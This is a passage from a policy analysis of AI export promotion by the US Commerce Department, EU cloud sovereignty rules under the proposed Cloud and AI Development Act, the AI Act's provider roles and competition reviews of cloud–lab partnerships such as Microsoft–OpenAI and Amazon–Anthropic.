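The special exception is for foreign companies that Commerce calls National Champion Enterprises. Such a company supplies the most value in Layer 1, or the models in Layer 3, in a package for its own country. A French cloud company could fill this role in a package for France but not in one for Germany. The consortium would still need an American anchor.

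Commerce will grant the exception only if its Secretary, after consulting other departments, finds that the foreign company's part in the package advances the American national interest. The applicant has to make this case in its proposal. The exception seems intended to let the United States still sell four layers to governments that insist on a local supplier for sensitive systems.

Newspapers also use "national champion" for American companies. On 15 November 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would soon name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be named AI national champions, WSJ reports*). None of these five could be a National Champion Enterprise under the April notice, because that category is only for foreign companies. Used this way, the phrase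 is a label for companies the government wants to help, and it has no conditions.

The two meanings of "national champion" could easily confuse a foreign buyer. A French ministry that asks for a package with a national champion might mean a French company, while an American official might think of Microsoft.

### What designation brings

Commerce designates packages, not companies. Amazon doesn't gain any general status from leading a successful consortium, and its sales outside the package stay as they were. A designated package can receive four kinds of help:

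- introductions to foreign officials, and advocacy for particular deals
- a place at the programme's events
- priority in the review of related export licences
- priority referrals to federal agencies that provide finance

Officials promise "one or more" of these, and only when they judge it to be in the American interest. Applicants may also request loans, guarantees, equity investment or political risk insurance, but each agency decides under its own rules. According to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, some of the support will come through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which brings several agencies together.

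Commerce doesn't guarantee finance, any particular advocacy, a sale or a licence. A package with advanced chips for a Malaysian operator still has to meet the rules that BIS tightened three days after the first designations. Priority review can shorten the wait, but officials apply the same standard.

Designation isn't exclusive, so Commerce can support another consortium, or a company outside the programme, seeking the same foreign contract. If packages led by AWS and Microsoft both offered GPT to a ministry in Jakarta, American diplomats might have to present both. Members get no immunity from antitrust law, so two cloud companies in one consortium would have to be careful about discussing prices.

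The application form reflects hybrid relationships more accurately than the five layers do. Applicants must explain which companies will build, own, operate, deliver and support the package, including any cloud or managed-service arrangements. Officials could use the answers to distinguish Claude on Bedrock from Claude Platform on AWS. But the membership test uses only the value supplied in each layer, so these details do not directly affect who must join.

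### The first 33 packages

Companies had filed 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June. The Secretary of Commerce would make the final decisions after consulting other departments, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). The program had no limit on the number of packages and no scoring formula. Any proposal that officials found to be in the national interest would be designated.

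On 16 November Commerce designated 33 packages, or 42% of applications. This was only the first group, so it hadn't necessarily rejected the other 45, and unsuccessful applicants may revise their proposals and reapply. The department's answers to applicants list possible reasons for refusal, including failure to meet the ownership rules, weak security, and a criminal investigation into export-control violations by someone associated with a member.

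The decisions took longer than planned. Commerce had intended to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so an application filed on the last day was due a decision by about 19 September. Requests for missing information may explain part of the delay.

Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, so several lead more than one. *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake among the leaders. Palo Alto Networks is best known for products in Layer 4 and Snowflake for products in Layer 2, so an anchor need not come from the package's more expensive layers.

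Salesforce, which sells business software, leads another consortium. According to *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026), the package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, and Salesforce's subsidiary Informatica manages the data. The package's AI agents use Salesforce's own xGen models as well as models from other companies. Under the value test, a lab that supplied more of Layer 3 than Salesforce did would have to join the consortium, even though a customer might think of the whole package as a Salesforce product.

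The roles of the largest AI companies are harder to infer from press reports. The Wall Street Journal's sources named companies, whereas Commerce designates packages. If the "more than two dozen" champions all belong to the 33 consortia, some must be ordinary members, because there are only 19 anchors. The report of 15 November doesn't establish whether Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI or Anthropic would lead a package, supply someone else's or do both. The Free Press Journal identifies Microsoft as an anchor, but not the other four.

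That report names only five of more than two dozen companies, and neither Google nor AMD, a chip company that competes with Nvidia, is among them. Their absence is very weak evidence that Commerce left them out.

Anthropic is on the reported list even though the Pentagon still treats the company as a supply-chain risk and Commerce has to consult the Pentagon on every designation. The two decisions do not formally conflict, since one concerns exports and the other concerns what the Pentagon buys, but a foreign defence ministry might well ask why it should buy a model that its American counterpart has excluded.

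### Deals that don't need the full stack

A second route opened on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form in response to a specific foreign deal. These consortia have to supply only the layers that the deal requires, and in March the International Trade Administration described their packages as "custom-made". The same officials choose both types of consortia.

Suppose a health ministry already has its own models and applications and needs only computing power. Under the April rules, AWS would have to lead or join a team that also offered data tools, models, security and applications, though the ministry wouldn't have to buy all of them. But in an on-demand consortium, AWS and a chip supplier could apply with Layer 1 alone. Who owns Claude or GPT wouldn't affect the application, because the deal wouldn't include a model.

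The same company can therefore be a full-stack exporter in one application and an infrastructure supplier in another. This probably fits the market better, because few buyers need all five layers at once. A government that already uses Azure, for example, is unlikely to replace it to buy a chatbot for its tax office.

### Whether companies would have made the deals anyway

The US government justifies the programme by arguing that countries are now choosing the AI systems they will use for years, and that it should help American companies supply them. William Kimmitt, head of the International Trade Administration, says the programme will support well-paid American jobs and help ensure that global AI infrastructure is "built on American technology, standards, and values". The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* makes a similar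 argument from outside the government. China is also promoting its AI abroad. Stan notes that Chinese state media said in October that Beijing had cleared the labs DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas.

Critics mostly accept the programme's aim but doubt that it will change who wins sales abroad. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft rather than a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Economists call the exports that happen only because of such a programme its additionality. If designated packages led to $5 billion of exports, but companies would have made $4 billion of those sales without help, the programme would have added only $1 billion.

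This worry predates the call for proposals. In December 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) advised Commerce to spend public money on exports that the private market "would not otherwise have delivered". ITIF, which studies technology policy, warned in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) that officials could slow partnerships that already worked. It wanted the programme to focus on markets that are strategically important or hard to enter.

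Commerce took up some of this advice. Under the notice, applicants must identify their foreign competitors, and Commerce favours markets where American involvement could "materially influence decisions" between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But Commerce may designate a package for any foreign market, and applicants don't have to show that a sale would fail without help. They may submit letters from interested buyers, which show demand but can also suggest the sale would go ahead regardless.

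*An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, an essay on the April notice, argues that the rules do little to counter two pressures: companies will prefer easy markets, where they would have sold anyway, and officials may favour deals that well-connected people want. The second risk is hard to dismiss because Commerce uses no scoring formula and gives no factor a fixed weight. But a formula would also have problems, since the value of a deal in Kenya or Vietnam depends on diplomatic judgements that are difficult to score.

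The criticism applies most strongly to the large cloud companies, which already have data centres and sales staff in many countries and offer chips, security and several labs' models together. A bank in São Paulo can buy Claude through Bedrock without the US government's help. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, reports that analysts doubt companies need the programme, since their global distribution seems to work largely fine. GPPi sees a risk that industry will free-ride on the government's efforts, or that the government will claim credit for deals it didn't cause.

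Smaller suppliers may gain more. A data-labelling firm with no office abroad would struggle to reach a foreign ministry alone, but could do so as a member of Microsoft's consortium. The value test doesn't favour such firms, because only the largest supplier in each layer has to be a member, but an anchor can still include them.

Government help could matter even to AWS or Microsoft when the obstacle is a government. A foreign ministry may worry that Washington will later cut off its chips, and an official introduction could reassure it. *America's AI Exports Program*, by the American think tank IFP, argues that the government has diplomatic, regulatory and economic tools that companies lack. But IFP also considers the programme's funding modest and says that officials lack the capacity to negotiate in every market, so they would have to choose a few.

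Priority licensing is the hardest benefit to assess. If it gets a package's chips to Thailand two months sooner, the exporter benefits, but the government is partly relieving a delay that its own licence requirement created. Unless BIS has more staff, it will also have to review other applications later. A company outside the programme could lose a sale as a result, and a count of the programme's successes wouldn't include that loss.

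Companies that use the on-demand route already have a particular deal in view when they apply, so they are more likely to close it without government help than companies offering a package with no buyer. But it is also easier to tell whether the deal needs help, because officials can ask the buyer what is holding it up. If the cause is a slow licence or a cheaper Chinese loan, Commerce has something to fix. If the parties are only waiting to sign, its help would add little beyond publicity.

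## European and British programmes for cloud and computing power

The Commerce Department checks that the packages it promotes abroad are sufficiently American. European governments are concerned instead with what an American owner, or the American government, could do to a service that a ministry or hospital depends on. European rules therefore classify cloud companies chiefly by who owns them, which country's laws bind them and who runs their systems.

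Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of its cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and hasn't recovered. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* reports a fall from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020, so the two sources must measure the market differently.

### The four levels of the Cloud and AI Development Act

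The Commission proposed the Act, known as CADA, on 3 June 2026, and it is not yet law. National ministers said in June that the wider package was "moving in the right direction", but their discussions were only beginning, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States say Tech Sovereignty Package is moving in the right*. In mid-November, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), still described CADA as a proposal. No cloud company holds a level under CADA, and the criteria may change.

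The criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) require providers at every level to be established in the EU and to keep customers' data there, with limited exceptions.

| Level | Control from outside the EU | Staff and support | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | By the provider itself |
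| 2 | Allowed, if the provider shows that foreigners can't read data, interrupt the service or impose their sanctions on it | In the EU | Independent audit |
| 3 | Not allowed, unless the Commission has recognised the country | In the EU, by EU citizens | Independent audit |
| 4 | Not allowed, and foreigners can't control the software's development either | In the EU, by EU citizens | Independent audit and a stricter cybersecurity certificate |

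CADA takes its definition of control from the EU's defence fund, where it means the ability to exercise decisive influence, directly or through other companies. As a company based in Seattle, Amazon can't qualify at any level. A German subsidiary could reach levels 1 and 2, but not level 3, because its parent is American. Auditors would also look at vetoes, board seats and commercial links, so Amazon might still be found to have control if it sold its shares but kept a long contract.

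Member states would have a year to identify the public activities that help preserve public order, such as policing, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. Other public bodies would need only level 1. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, puts about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1. Their share of spending could be lower, because one defence contract may be worth more than those of many town halls. A buyer could also avoid the rules if no adequate recognised service existed, if a similar tender had recently failed or if compliance would cost too much. Private companies could generally buy from anyone.

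The European Commission could open level 3 to companies from a particular country, but the United States would struggle to meet the conditions. The country must have no measures that force a provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two Claude models, was both kinds of measure. Irion still sees a risk that the Commission will recognise a country after lawmakers have adopted the Act, and wants it to consult the public first.

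### American suppliers, chips and models

A US cloud company has a better chance at level 3 as a supplier. A European-controlled provider could use American software if it blocked remote features that might disrupt the service, let auditors inspect the security-relevant source code and had a plan to replace the software. At this level, the ownership test covers only subcontractors that may need access to classified or sensitive information.

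CADA scales up ideas from France's existing certification scheme, SecNumCloud, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Under that scheme, the French defence company Thales controls the provider S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software in French data centres. This arrangement would probably fail CADA's level 4, because Google decides how the software develops.

The European Commission excludes hardware from the criteria, so the origin of the chips doesn't affect a provider's level, although the servers must be in the EU. But the criteria do seem to cover the software that prepares a model to run on Trainium, as well as Nvidia's equivalent. Read strictly, level 4 could exclude most AI services on American chips because American companies control that software.

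The Commission wants the levels to cover providers of "cloud and artificial intelligence services", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Hosted models are harder to assign to a level because the annexes don't explain how to audit a model's weights, which an auditor can't read like source code. If weights count as a software component, Claude can't be part of a level 4 service, because Anthropic controls Claude's development.

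A model's terms of use could affect a cloud service's level as much as the model's owner does. Google's managed version of Claude Fable 5 requires customers to share prompts and replies with Anthropic. At level 2, Anthropic would have to handle that data in the EU and have staff and an established company there. A service that qualified with one model could therefore lose its level when the customer switched to another, even if the cloud company and building stayed the same.

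The rule on training also has a gap. From level 2 upwards, providers can't let a foreign-operated AI system train on data "generated by using" the service. Irion points out that this wording doesn't clearly protect all customer data, such as the files a ministry uploads. The list of evidence for auditors refers more broadly to data "processed or generated", but the European Commission calls that list indicative.

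### The Commission's scorecard for its own purchases

The Commission already has a different test for some of its own contracts. It published the Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for a €180 million purchase of cloud services for EU institutions. The framework rates a service from 0 to 4 on eight objectives:

- **0:** companies outside the EU have exclusive control.
- **1:** EU law applies, but the EU has limited means of enforcing it.
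- **2:** the EU can enforce its law, but important foreign dependencies remain.
- **3:** European companies have meaningful but incomplete influence.
- **4:** the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependency.

The buyer sets a minimum for each sovereignty objective and rejects any bid that falls short. It then ranks the remaining bids partly by a weighted sovereignty score. The supply chain objective has the largest weight, 20%, and covers where companies design and make the hardware. Other objectives cover ownership and legal jurisdiction.

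Unlike CADA, the framework therefore takes account of chips. A US cloud that got half marks for its supply chain would lose 10 points out of 100, and a European cloud that uses many Nvidia chips could lose as many. Whether a US company can win depends on each contract's minimums, so the same subsidiary might qualify for one contract and not another.

### Gigafactories and strategic data centres

AI gigafactories are computing sites for training and running AI models, each planned to hold about 100,000 advanced AI chips. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five of them, with private investors paying most of the cost. The EU pays its share through EuroHPC, its supercomputing partnership, whose rules it amended in January 2026 to allow this. The sites are meant to give European businesses and researchers broad access to computing power.

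Consortia apply for gigafactories, and a site must be in the EU. Who controls a company matters here too, but less predictably than at level 3. The Digital Europe Programme, which partly funds EuroHPC, allows the EU to restrict or exclude foreign-controlled companies for security reasons. A US cloud company's subsidiary would have to check the conditions of each call before trying to lead or join a consortium.

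Supplying the chips is a much safer role for an American company, because no European company sells AI chips that could fill a gigafactory. Once Amazon sells Trainium3 outside AWS, it could supply hardware to a gigafactory that its cloud business couldn't run, and hosting Claude or GPT wouldn't help it qualify.

CADA would add another status, the "strategic project", as part of a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026). To qualify, a data centre would have to meet two of five criteria, none of which concerns ownership. One is the use of chips designed or made in the EU. A US-owned site could qualify by supporting hospitals and relieving a regional shortage of computing, so the Commission might support building a data centre whose services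 the police couldn't buy.

### Who is the provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, sorts companies by what they do with AI. It doesn't cover sovereignty, as the European Commission notes, so an American lab and a French one have almost the same duties.

The main duties fall on the provider. For a general-purpose model, this is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations.

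A cloud company that only hosts another company's model is not the model's provider. Anthropic is the provider of Claude whether AWS runs it on Bedrock or Anthropic runs it on Claude Platform. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository likewise remains its provider.

AWS may not be a distributor either. The Act defines a distributor as a company that makes an AI system available, and a model becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. AWS would be a distributor if it resold a finished chatbot from Anthropic, but selling access to the model alone through an API apparently gives it neither role. If Amazon built an assistant around Claude and sold it under its own name, Amazon would be the provider of that system and Anthropic would still be the provider of the model.

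A company can also become a provider by changing a model. The guidelines suggest a threshold: the change must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, or about two weeks of computing on 20,000 H100s. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A company above the threshold has duties only for its own changes.

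If OpenAI developed a model for Amazon and Amazon put it on the market as its own, Amazon would be the provider under the Act, because it had the model developed. But if Amazon merely relabelled a GPT model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, it is unclear which company would be the provider. The Act's only explicit rule on relabelling covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and transfers the provider's duties to the company that adds its name.

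### Claude on Trainium in Frankfurt

Suppose Amazon's German subsidiary runs Claude on Trainium3 chips in Frankfurt and sells it to public bodies through Bedrock. If CADA passed unchanged, a school office could probably buy the service at level 1, but a police force that needed level 3 could not buy it.

Level 2 would be the difficult one, because Amazon would have to show that an order like Lutnick's couldn't stop the service. It has a technical argument, since the weights would already be in Frankfurt, in an account Anthropic couldn't enter. But the letter also covered transfers within a foreign country, and Amazon's managers in Seattle could face American penalties if the subsidiary continued the service. An auditor would have to decide whether the German directors could really refuse an instruction from their owner.

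Changing one element at a time shows which ones matter:

| Operator | Model | Chips | Highest level it might reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's German subsidiary | Claude | Trainium | 2 |
| Amazon's German subsidiary | Claude | Nvidia | 2 |
| Amazon's German subsidiary | An open model from Mistral | Trainium | 2 |
| A German-owned cloud | Claude | Trainium | 3, if Anthropic has no access to sensitive data |
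| A German-owned cloud | An open model from Mistral | Trainium | 4, but only if the chips' software passes |

The operator's owner matters most. Amazon's role as chip designer has no effect below level 4, and at level 4 it matters only through its software. Under the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, by contrast, both the chips and the model could change the score. Under the AI Act, Anthropic is the provider of Claude in every row that includes it, whoever owns the cloud.

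### Britain's more open approach

Britain has no equivalent of CADA's levels. Its Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers exclude a supplier that threatens national security, but doesn't put American-owned clouds in a separate category.

Data centres in the British government's AI growth zones get help with planning permission and grid connections. The government chooses the zones largely for their land and power, and has asked for sites that could reach at least 500 megawatts. American companies can take part, and a site like Amazon's in Frankfurt would face no ownership test in a zone. When ministers named a zone in north-east England in September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia had plans to put computing power there with the British firm Nscale.

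American companies are mostly suppliers in Britain's public computing programme. The AI Research Resource gives researchers time on publicly funded supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,400 Nvidia chips. The University of Bristol runs the machine, so the state controls who uses it, though it depends on an American company to design the chips. The government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are statements of intent and don't make either lab an approved supplier.

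Britain is a foreign country under CADA, so a British-owned cloud would be excluded from level 3 unless the Commission recognised Britain. In CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026), British business groups joined American, Japanese, Canadian and Australian ones in writing to EU ministers about the proposal.

### Whether sovereignty tests are worth their cost

Nine days after the Commission presented its package, a leading American model abruptly went offline, according to Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*. The date matches that of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The shutdown gave supporters of the tests a vivid example, since European customers had done nothing wrong and had no say in it.

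However, the example supports the case for European models more than the case for European clouds. A German-owned cloud that relied on Anthropic's service would also have lost access to Fable. It could have kept running the model only if it had its own copy of the weights and was willing to ignore the order. A ministry using an open model on a European cloud would have been unaffected.

The European Commission argues that the "sovereign" cloud services American companies sell in Europe don't solve the basic problem, because those companies remain subject to American law. Yet Irion observes that level 2 leaves room for such services. The Commission may have had little choice, since a strict test for every public body would have immediately excluded most of the market.

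Critics on the other side object mainly to the costs. If a risk assessment required a new provider, a public body would have at most 12 months to move. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, let the proposal proceed but asked the Commission to include migration costs in the summary of costs and benefits. Raconteur also warns that public bodies could end up with certified providers that can't handle serious AI work.

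Much of the lobbying comes from companies with money at stake. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. European telecoms companies, some of which sell cloud services themselves, want "ambitious but proportionate" requirements, according to Connect Europe (2026).

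Irion objects that CADA ignores hardware, although hardware and software dependence are closely connected. A German-owned cloud at level 3 could still need American chips for every expansion, and the US government could restrict them. There is a reasonable case for dealing with software first, because a foreign operator can switch off a hosted model within hours, while chips already in Frankfurt would keep working after an export ban. But those chips will eventually need replacing, and an AI service that can't buy new ones will soon fall behind.

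## Competition reviews of cloud and lab partnerships

CADA would classify cloud companies by who controls them. Competition authorities have instead studied whether a cloud company can control a lab it invests in. An investor whose shares carry almost no votes might still sway the lab's decisions if it also supplies the lab's computing.

Suppose a cloud company owns 14% of a lab's shares, with no voting rights, and the lab wants to sell its models through a competing cloud company. The investor can't forbid the deal. But if it also runs the lab's data centres, it could hint that next year's chips may arrive late, and the lab might drop the plan. Shareholder registers don't show this kind of influence, so the authorities also had to read contracts and internal documents.

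### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to answer questions. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it do this even if it doesn't suspect a company of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September 2024. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by FTC staff, describes the results and covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

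Because staff had to protect trade secrets, they often wrote that "at least one" partnership included a particular right, without naming the partnership. The deals have also changed considerably since 2024. The study is therefore better evidence of what such contracts can contain than of what any one of them contains now.

| Subject | What FTC staff found |
|---|---|
| Influence | At least one cloud company could advise the lab's management, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions |
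| New models | At least one lab couldn't release a model on its own service before releasing it on its partner's cloud |
| Computing | Labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, sometimes at unusually big discounts |
| Technology | Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, such as its models or training methods |
| Staff | At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company |
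| Business data | At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance information |

The internal documents also show why cloud companies found these deals attractive. One company reasoned that if its partner lab couldn't pay for the computing it had promised to buy, the company could resell the capacity or use it itself. Another wanted to keep a major lab from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

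Staff named three main risks. The first was lock-in, because a lab that has promised to spend billions with one cloud company and written its software for that company's chips will find it expensive to leave. Moving can also be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and a note in its public code suggests it was still moving 17 months later.

Staff also worried that the partnerships could leave other labs short of computing power and skilled people. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for short periods. AI chips were scarce everywhere at the time, so the statement doesn't show that the company favoured its partner. The evidence on talent is weaker still. Staff pointed to the heads of the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, who moved to Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024, but those moves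 came from deals separate from the partnerships.

The remaining risk was that cloud companies would use confidential information from labs to build competing products.

### The commissioners' disagreement

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Two Republican commissioners voted to publish the study but dissented from its section on risks. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and told readers to skip it "or read it with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of five companies couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry.

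Ferguson has a good case against the predictions, because staff hadn't gathered evidence from rival labs or customers and said themselves that the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope. But readers who took Ferguson's advice would also miss the facts in the section. For example, staff report that at least one cloud company tracks how often customers use its own models compared with other labs' models, and uses that information to make business decisions.

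*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) raises objections and suggests that future studies instead examine whether contracts between cloud companies and labs contain terms that restrict free speech in consumer products.

Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after the study came out. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected the new leadership to examine the AI sector more closely. The study didn't oblige any company to change a contract.

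The Justice Department came closer to breaking up a partnership in November 2024, when it proposed making Google sell its stake in Anthropic as part of the case over Google's search monopoly. It dropped that demand in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

### The British decisions

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships under merger law. It can review a deal only if two companies have "ceased to be distinct", which happens when one gains a certain level of control over the other. British law recognises three levels:

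- **Material influence:** the investor can affect the other company's commercial policy.
- **De facto control:** the investor can determine that policy.
- **A controlling interest:** the investor has outright legal control, normally through a majority of the votes.

A move to a higher level can count as a new merger. The deal must also meet a size test, which in 2024 required the target to have a UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA has four months to act from when the deal takes place or its main facts become known, whichever is later.

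| Partnership | Decision | Level of control | Why the CMA stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | The deal was too small on both measures |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | None | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019 | Microsoft hadn't gained de facto control |

The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* says Amazon had a right to hear first about any possible change of control at Anthropic, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA accepted that consultation rights and computing contracts could contribute to material influence, especially if a lab came to depend on its supplier. The CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence, because Anthropic's British sales were too low.

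Anthropic would almost certainly meet the turnover test today. Even if only 1% of its April 2026 run-rate revenue of $30 billion came from Britain, that would be $300 million, well above both the old threshold and the £100 million one that replaced it in 2025. The CMA would still need a recent event that gave Amazon influence over Anthropic or increased its existing influence, and buying more non-voting shares might not be enough.

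Google's stake in Anthropic came with no voting rights or board seats. Google could advise Anthropic's management on important matters, but the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA also read many internal documents and found no sign that Google could materially influence Anthropic. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude compete directly, but the CMA can't review a deal between competitors if neither has influence over the other.

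### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The Microsoft case was the closest of the three. The CMA opened it in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft helped him return. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before it became public. It then offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to leave unless he came back. The CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced these events but didn't drive them.

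Microsoft's power over OpenAI came more from supplying its computing than from owning its shares. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years, and the CMA found that this let it put significant pressure on the lab. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft lacked even material influence. In September 2024, OpenAI changed its account and described five "critical inputs" that Microsoft could use as leverage, but the CMA redacted the list in its published decision.

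OpenAI's other deals were mixed evidence on whether Microsoft could determine its policy. In 2023 OpenAI discussed working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration never happened. But OpenAI made a deal with Apple, raised money from new investors and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers. In January 2025, while the CMA was still investigating, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. The CMA gave this change particular weight when it decided that Microsoft couldn't determine OpenAI's policy.

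The CMA could no longer act on the material influence that Microsoft had held over OpenAI since 2019, because the time limit had passed. It hadn't investigated in 2019 because OpenAI wasn't selling anything in Britain. This is a general weakness of merger law for AI labs, because a cloud company may gain influence over a lab before the lab has sales, and by the time the sales are large enough to cause concern, the deal may be too old to review.

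TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure to promote economic growth had affected the CMA's decision on the partnership. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* page dates the formal launch to 4 March 2025 and the decision to the next day, but officials had been collecting evidence for 15 months by then, so the one-day gap is little indication of how carefully they worked. They also stressed that the decision didn't clear the partnership of competition concerns.

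### Regulating the cloud instead of the deal

A merger review covers one partnership at a time, whereas the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts continuing duties on "gatekeepers", large digital platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission named AWS and Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers on 8 December 2026 (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply.

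Neither AWS nor Azure had met the DMA's usual numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Users are harder to count for a cloud service than for a social network. If a bank runs its app on AWS, it isn't obvious whether AWS has one user or all the bank's customers. The Commission can still designate a service after a market investigation (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). It opened investigations of both services in November 2025 (European Commission, 2025, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*) and reached a preliminary view against both companies in June 2026.

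The Commission found that businesses depend heavily on AWS and Azure and that proprietary technology makes them hard to leave. It also said large investments in AI were reinforcing these problems. A gatekeeper can't stop its users from switching between software services on its platform, and it must let them move their data out continuously and in real time. A gatekeeper that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

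It is uncertain how well these duties fit cloud services. Kirkwood notes that the DMA's drafters wrote few of its articles with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law can deal with the sector's problems. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court and that Microsoft has complained that the Commission left out Google Cloud. Kirkwood gives worldwide market shares of about 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud.

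In January 2025, an inquiry into the cloud market by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) provisionally found that AWS, Microsoft and Google had strong positions in renting out AI chips. Its final decision in July recommended that the CMA consider investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status". That status would let the CMA set rules of conduct for each company, but the recommendation alone didn't require either to change anything.

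### What a host can learn about a rival's plans

A cloud company can learn something about a lab's plans from the lab's orders for computing power. If a lab reserves 100,000 linked chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and each chip does 500 trillion useful operations per second, the lab could train a model with up to 3.9 × 10^26 operations. The cloud company can calculate this limit before training starts, but it can't tell from the order what data the lab will use, or whether the lab plans one big model or many smaller experiments.

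The FTC's documents show that cloud companies value this kind of knowledge. One company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs and expected the knowledge to make its chips, networks and data centres more competitive. This is evidence that the infrastructure business used the information, but not that the people building the company's own models saw it.

A cloud company that hosts a lab's models learns more about the lab's customers than about its next model. Even if nobody reads the prompts, billing records can show that insurers are moving from Claude to GPT, or that customers are sending longer documents. The cloud company could use this data to decide which kind of model to build next. The FTC points out that the host may have this data for every lab in its catalogue, including labs it has no special partnership with.

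A lab's requests for chip features give the earliest signs of its plans. If Anthropic asked Annapurna for twice as much memory per chip, Amazon could guess that Anthropic expected larger models, longer documents or more users at once, though it couldn't be sure which. A request for an unusual number format would reveal more, since it might point to a particular training method.

Co-design can also pass information from one lab to another without any breach of confidence. Once Amazon adds a feature that Anthropic requested and publishes the chip's manual, OpenAI's engineers can read about the feature. They may not know that Anthropic requested it, but they can see that Amazon thought it worth the space on the chip.

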